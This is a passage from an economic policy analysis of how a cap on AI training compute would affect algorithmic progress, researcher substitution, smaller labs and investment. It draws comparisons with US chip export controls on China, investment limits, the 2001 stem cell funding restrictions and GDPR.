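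Gundlach and colleagues conclude from this evidence that limits on compute may substantially slow progress in algorithms. The apparent conflict with Barnett arises because the two studies measure different things. Barnett counts how many methods researchers could have discovered and weights them equally, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how valuable each method is at a given scale. The transformer took among the least compute to discover of the methods in Barnett's catalogue, but it is the most valuable method in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, and most of its value appeared in runs thousands of times larger than the original experiments.

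Suppose a new method saves no compute at 10^21 FLOP, but above that it cuts compute needs by a factor that doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. Gundlach and colleagues find that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows slightly faster than this. The method would cut compute needs by a factor of 8 at 10^24 FLOP, 16 at 10^25 and 64 at 10^27. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a lab could gain at most a factor of 16. A team that could test only at 10^21 FLOP would see no benefit and might discard the method.

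How much a cap slows progress therefore depends on its level. At 10^25 FLOP, labs would keep all the gains current methods have made so far, since the estimated 3,360-fold improvement applies to a run almost 800 times smaller than that. They would lose the further gains from applying those methods at ever larger scales. A cap near 10^21 FLOP could also prevent researchers from recognizing good methods.

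Slower progress would also prolong the advantage of labs that could keep using large models trained before the cap. The earlier estimate of 22 months to match GPT-5 at 10^25 FLOP depends on methods improving 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation puts the historical rate lower, at about 2.1-fold a year, even including the gains from growing scale. Matching GPT-5 would take two and a half years at that rate, and more than four and a half years at 1.5-fold a year.

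A cap also helps a small lab that can afford a run at the limit. Without a cap, the leader's larger budget buys more operations and lets it get more out of methods that improve with scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited the biggest developers most for this reason. If everyone trains at the same limit, a published method is worth about as much to the small lab as to the leader.

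### Can researchers replace compute?

A lab that can't use more compute might hire more researchers instead. Economists measure how well this works with the elasticity of substitution, written σ:

σ = (% change in compute per researcher) / (% change in wages relative to the price of compute)

If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages and labs respond by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole project.

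The difference starts small and becomes very large. The table shows how much research output grows if a lab hires more researchers but its compute stays the same. It uses the standard constant-elasticity formula and gives both inputs equal weight.

| σ | Twice as many researchers | Ten times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.33-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 3.2-fold |
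| 2.58 | 1.47-fold | 4.6-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double output. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed in its main model that σ is one, which implies that labs always spend the same share of their research budget on compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from AI companies' spending and got two opposite answers. When they measured compute as the amount of computation, σ was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace researchers.

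Counting instead how many experiments a company could afford at the size of a frontier model gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Frontier models grew so fast that each full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper.

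The right measure depends on whether researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. If so, they can do a lot with little compute, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. If important methods show their value only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, full-size experiments matter more.

In this second case, a training cap stops the price of a full-size experiment from rising, because it fixes the size of the largest run. The lab with $6.3 billion for experiments and data could afford about a dozen runs at $500 million each, but about 250 at the $25 million cost of a run at the cap. Its researchers could test many more ideas at the largest legal size, so the shortage of experiments would ease. They would learn little about larger models, but nobody could legally build those.

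A hardware cap would have no such benefit. It would fix the number of operations available for experiments, and if σ is near zero, new researchers would add almost nothing. If σ is 2.58, a lab under a hardware cap could still make progress by hiring, but ten times as many researchers would produce less than five times as much research.

Labs may struggle to find enough researchers. In a survey published in 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, questioned more than 400 AI researchers. More of them named talent than compute as an important factor in a project's success, as the top priority for extra money, and as a limit on what they could attempt. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Academics spent less on compute than researchers in industry but reported using similar amounts of hardware.

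The survey is old for this field. Anthropic now spends more than 20 times as much on compute in a quarter as it did in all of 2023. Even when the survey was taken, the respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and they were more like today's frontier researchers than the average respondent was.

If good researchers are still scarce, part of the money freed by a cap would go to higher pay without producing much more research. The lab in the first column could pay each of 2,000 researchers an extra $300,000 a year. Its research spending would rise by the full $600 million, while smaller labs would find it harder to keep the people they need to compete.

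## What chip controls and funding limits have done to investment

The closest thing to a working limit on AI compute is the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China. It resembles a hardware cap on one country's labs but not on their foreign rivals. The United States has also restricted investment in Chinese AI. Its 2001 limits on federal funding for stem cell research are an older and better-studied example of a major funder restricting its support.

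### American chip controls since 2022

The first controls, in October 2022, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and some of the equipment for making them. In response, Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower links between chips, until stricter rules in October 2023 stopped those sales too. Since November 2023, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have also needed licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

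The controls have been both tightened and loosened. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce that system. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge some applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

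The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing limits. Suppliers anywhere now need a license to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent company, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a license.

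The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of speed, or roughly the combined speed of 760 H100s. At the efficiency Denain and Wu assume, that many chips would take about 20 months to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

### How much compute Chinese labs can get

Renting had become a major source of compute for Chinese companies. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that estimated China's remote access to foreign compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The new rule could cut off much of this access.

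China's domestic data centers are much smaller than the largest American one. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the biggest in China. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 if the estimate for Colossus 2 is right. China's rented foreign compute was about twelve times the central estimate for Horinger.

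China has plenty of buildings and power for AI, but chips are much scarcer. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. Because Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get, extra money alone would mostly raise prices in the short run.

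Labs can train on Chinese chips, but it costs more. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this partly to unstable, poorly documented software, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

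Some restricted chips may still reach Chinese labs. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). If the accusation is true, Moonshot's progress is weaker evidence of what a lab can do under a strict limit.

Moonshot expects further restrictions to slow it down. Losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the time between its major releases from the usual six months to twelve or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

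Such a delay would hurt Moonshot more than the same delay under a general cap. Based on Zhang and colleagues' estimates, if only Moonshot slowed down, its old model would have almost no market share left after a year. If a cap halved the whole industry's pace, the old model would keep about a fifth of its share.

### Chinese spending under the controls

Investment in Chinese chips and data centers has grown despite the controls, and partly because of them. In May 2024 the Chinese government created a $47.5 billion fund for the chip industry, according to *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

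TrendForce's *China’s A-Share Chip Firms Reportedly Pour ¥68B into R&D* (2025) reports that 228 listed Chinese chip companies spent 68 billion yuan, about 10 percent of their revenue, on research and development in nine months. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls made China's effort to build its own chip industry more urgent and better coordinated. The controls can't explain all of the spending, because the government had set up chip funds in 2014 and 2019, and companies everywhere were spending more on AI.

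More spending doesn't guarantee a proportional increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far and projects that the total will reach $13.3 billion in early 2028, an increase of 108 percent, while compute rises only 74 percent. But the spending is also building a Chinese industry that may later need fewer imports. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's usable supply in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows, although Nvidia's lead per chip will also have grown by then.

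A 2007 American rule provides better evidence that controls can increase research spending. It restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods from the 18 removed categories.

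The restricted group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent of their earlier average, and its imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55 percent. The group's research spending rose 49 percent and its patent applications rose 41 percent relative to the other group. The increases appeared quickly and grew over time. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also filed more than four times as many related patents as before.

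The comparison is imperfect because officials didn't choose the 18 categories at random. They considered each product's military uses, how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries sold it, so the companies buying the removed products might have developed differently anyway. More patents also don't show that the Chinese companies were better off than they would have been with the imports. But the companies and their suppliers clearly put more money and effort into research, including research on goods that foreign companies already knew how to make.

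Newer studies look at the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that American companies can't supply without a license. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that the research intensity of Chinese manufacturers rose 16.6 percent in the year after they were listed, partly because of government subsidies. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise when revenue falls. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that being on the list cut revenue by 58 percent, jobs by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent. If a company's revenue fell 58 percent and its research intensity rose 16.6 percent, it would spend about half as much on research as before.

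This calculation shows why a rise in research intensity is weak evidence for a rise in research. It doesn't prove that listed companies cut research, because the two studies use different companies and periods. Individual companies can do much better than the average. Z.ai, for example, went on the list in January 2025 and sold shares to the public in Hong Kong a year later.

Chinese companies under export controls can try to copy goods that exist elsewhere, with help from a government that wants them to succeed. Labs under a general cap would have no legal substitute for larger training runs, and the government that subsidizes their research might also enforce the cap. Research spending could still rise, but it would probably go into the methods and data discussed in the last section rather than into replacing the restricted compute.

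### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that achieved more because its resources were limited. Bornstein and Bedi argue that lacking the best chips gave Chinese developers a strong reason to find efficient methods. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for its early models.

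Some of DeepSeek's methods do fit the argument closely. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, whose links to neighboring chips run at less than half the speed of the H100's. Its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was moving. A lab with H100s would have had less reason to do this.

DeepSeek also used methods that would have been useful to any lab. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Google had published very large models of this kind by 2021, before the controls. DeepSeek also compressed the information that the model stores about earlier text, so long conversations need less memory, and did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than longer ones.

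V3's overall efficiency is close to the general trend. Its training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's took 2.1×10^25, or 6.4 times as much. V3 came out 21 months later. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, as in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen by a factor of 6.1 in that time. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the trend somewhat, but not by enough to need a special explanation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar argument in a January 2025 essay, though he supports the controls and runs a competing lab.

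In the same 2024 interview, nearly two years after the first controls, Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to weaker training methods and half to getting less out of their data. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that DeepSeek was far less efficient than Microsoft.

Labs with unrestricted access to chips also have reasons to save compute. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, which suggests that it runs its models much more efficiently, although cleaner electricity may account for part of the cut. American labs have also run short of chips. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, cites OpenAI's decision to shut down its video app, Sora, and use the compute elsewhere. Albergotti's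 opinion is that shortages focus companies, but the article gives no data on whether they produce better research.

The controls therefore probably influenced which ways of saving compute DeepSeek looked for more than how fast the whole field became efficient. DeepSeek still found good methods, which fits Barnett's conclusion that most such methods take little compute to discover. But better methods didn't fully replace compute. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with fewer FLOP, and proposed more pre-training to fix this.

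DeepSeek could also learn from labs that the controls didn't restrict, as it did when it followed OpenAI's o1 with its own reasoning model. If a cap applied to every developer, no lab could legally explore what larger models can do, so followers would have less to learn from.

### What the controls did to American suppliers

Chip controls also restrict the companies that sell chips. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American companies whose Chinese customers had been added to a US government control list. It compared these companies with others of similar size in the same industries that sold to other Chinese customers.

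In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent more than expected given the overall market. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. Over the next three years, their revenue fell 8.6 percent and their employment 6.6 percent relative to the other companies. Many also stopped selling to Chinese customers that weren't on any list, perhaps because they feared these customers would resell the goods. They didn't find enough new customers in America or allied countries to replace the Chinese customers they lost.

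Capital spending didn't fall significantly. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the companies cut staff instead because the controls hadn't changed their long-term opportunities much. The study doesn't measure research spending.

The listed Chinese companies replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. Their suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue. For example, Chinese chip makers bought more equipment from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands introduced its own restrictions.

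CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research spending by 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after each set of controls, giving every company equal weight. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, research spending rose by about 30 percent both at the companies that reported an effect and at the others. After the October 2022 controls, it rose by 68 percent at affected companies and 27 percent at the others.

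The controls almost certainly didn't cause that difference. They covered AI chips and the equipment to make them, so the affected companies gained the most from the AI boom, which began at about the same time. Without the controls, these companies' research spending might have grown even faster. But the study shows that losing some Chinese sales didn't stop them from investing while demand elsewhere was growing quickly.

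A complete break with China would be more expensive. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) projects that American companies would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan, Japan and China would together gain about $71 billion, so most of the sales would move to competitors. The projection comes from a think tank that wants fewer controls.

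A cap on every developer would affect chip makers differently from export controls. Foreign rivals could not take over sales for training runs that were illegal everywhere, and no unrestricted labs would remain whose growing demand could make up for the loss. Chip makers would have to rely on sales for inference and smaller experiments, so their research budgets, which held up under the export controls, could fall.

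### Limits on investment in Chinese AI

In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. The Treasury Department's rule took effect in January 2025. It bans Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires them to report investments in companies developing systems above 10^23. Lower thresholds apply to some systems, such as those trained mainly on biological data. The rule also bans investment in companies that develop AI for military use, regardless of the system's size.

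This funding limit applies at the same compute level as the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, and it wouldn't have covered many of China's best models. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 but took less compute than that threshold, so judged on compute alone, Americans could have invested in the project as long as they reported the investment.

American money had been important to Chinese AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2023 that American investors took part in 17 percent of investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. Those deals accounted for 37 percent of the money the companies raised, including what Chinese and other investors contributed to the same deals.

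Most of the fall in American venture investment in China came before the restrictions. It dropped from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, the year before Biden's order, according to PitchBook figures reported by Reuters. China's government had cracked down on its technology companies and made foreign stock listings harder, so investors had fewer ways to make a profit. Expectations of American limits were at most one of several reasons for the drop.

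Private investment in Chinese AI fell too. These are estimates from Stanford University's *AI Index*, in billions of dollars.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| United States | 47.4 | 67.2 | 109.1 |

Chinese investment was 31 percent lower in 2024 than in 2022, while American investment more than doubled. The figures leave out much of the state's funding and large companies' spending on their own AI, the sources that grew in China. They also end before the Treasury's ban began, so they can't show its effect.

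Chinese companies, the state and some foreign investors supplied much of the money that labs still raised. Alibaba spent about $800 million on a 36 percent stake in Moonshot. A fund owned by Saudi Arabia's national oil company invested in Z.ai in 2024, and state-backed investors in Hangzhou put in more than 1 billion yuan the next year. In January 2025 the Chinese government also created a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI. Z.ai and MiniMax raised more than $1 billion between them when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The American rule exempts publicly traded shares, so Americans can buy stock in both companies.

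Investors and companies also reorganized. In 2023 the American firm Sequoia Capital announced that its Chinese business would become a separate company, HongShan, which kept investing in Chinese start-ups. Manus, an AI agent company that started in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 after taking money from the American investor Benchmark.

Private funding for Chinese AI fell, mostly for reasons other than chip controls and funding limits, and its sources changed. The new sources could make it harder for small labs to stay independent, because Alibaba both invests in Moonshot and competes with it, and state funds may have aims other than profit. A ban on funding for advanced AI everywhere, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, would leave fewer replacement investors, because Saudi or Chinese investors can replace Americans only while their own governments allow it.

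### The 2001 limits on stem cell funding

In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for human embryonic stem cell research only on cell lines that already existed. A cell line is a culture that keeps reproducing itself, which lets many laboratories use cells from one embryo. Researchers could still legally create and study new lines with other money.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how this affected American research. They counted later papers that cited the founding discoveries in human embryonic stem cells, and compared them with papers that cited similar discoveries in other fields, such as RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. They did this separately for American and foreign authors. Together, these two comparisons separate the effect of the policy from general changes in American biology and from the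 worldwide growth of stem cell research.

American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the level the comparison predicted. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards. The recovery came mainly from researchers at leading American universities and from Americans who worked with foreign partners.

American research on human embryonic stem cells still grew, though it fell below the expected level. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) counted about 10 American papers out of 30 in 2002, and 20 out of 77 in 2004. The American share fell from a third to about a quarter because research elsewhere grew faster.

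Other American funders gradually filled the gap. In 2004 a Harvard team announced 17 new cell lines created with private money from sources such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large medical charity. Later that year California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research over about ten years, or up to $300 million a year. The federal government spent around $40 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. New Jersey, Connecticut, New York and other states also set up programs. Lawsuits delayed most of California's money until 2007, so the new money took years to reach many laboratories.

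Total funding for stem cell research in the United States was therefore probably higher than it would have been without the limits. California's voters might not have approved so much money if the federal government had funded the research freely. Some of the new money went into duplicate equipment, because laboratories had to keep federally funded work separate from work on new cell lines.

Famous universities recovered better than smaller ones because they could more easily attract donors and foreign partners, so the limits favored institutions that already had money and connections. An AI funding limit might do the same. For example, if a government stopped paying for large academic training runs, labs with their own revenue would hardly be affected.

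The comparison with a training cap is weak for two reasons. Bush restricted one source of money and left the research legal, whereas a training cap forbids the work no matter who pays for it. Also, a charity can easily fund a stem cell project, which might cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, while even a training run at 10^25 FLOP costs about $25 million.

### Rules that raise costs for young companies

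The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, made it more expensive to collect and use personal data. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after that date. The number of European deals fell by about a quarter relative to the United States, and the newest companies lost the most.

The method can't fully separate lost investment from investment that moved elsewhere. Suppose Europe and America each had 100 deals before the law, and 10 then moved from Europe to America. Europe would have 90 and America 110, a difference of 20, even though the total hadn't changed. The law also applies to American companies with European customers, which could make the measured difference too small.

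Later studies suggest that the law hurt small companies more than large ones. Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared when the law took effect, and that new app launches fell by half. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites initially used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, and that the market for these services became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google gaining share. But by the end of 2018 the websites were using as many suppliers as before, so the early results exaggerate the law's lasting effect.

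These results are a reason to worry about the paperwork that might come with a cap, such as licenses and audits, more than about the cap itself. Privacy rules cost small companies more per customer, but a training cap of 10^25 FLOP would restrict only developers large enough to exceed it.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies from such duties, but this can discourage them from growing. In France, many labor rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied how French companies responded when demand for their exports rose. Most filed more patents, but companies just below 50 employees responded much less, since growing would have brought them under the rules.

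Aghion and colleagues fitted an economic model to these data and estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by more than 5 percent, about as much as a 2.5 percent tax on profits would. Nearly all of the loss was in minor improvements. A company with a major invention expected to grow far beyond 50 employees, so the threshold hardly affected its decision to innovate.

SB 27 would create a similar threshold for AI developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. A slow-growing lab might keep its spending just below that amount, making it a weaker competitor to the leaders. A fast-growing lab would have little incentive to do this. If its research spending grew 4.5-fold a year, as Anthropic's revenue has, it would rise from $900 million to $1 billion in less than four weeks.
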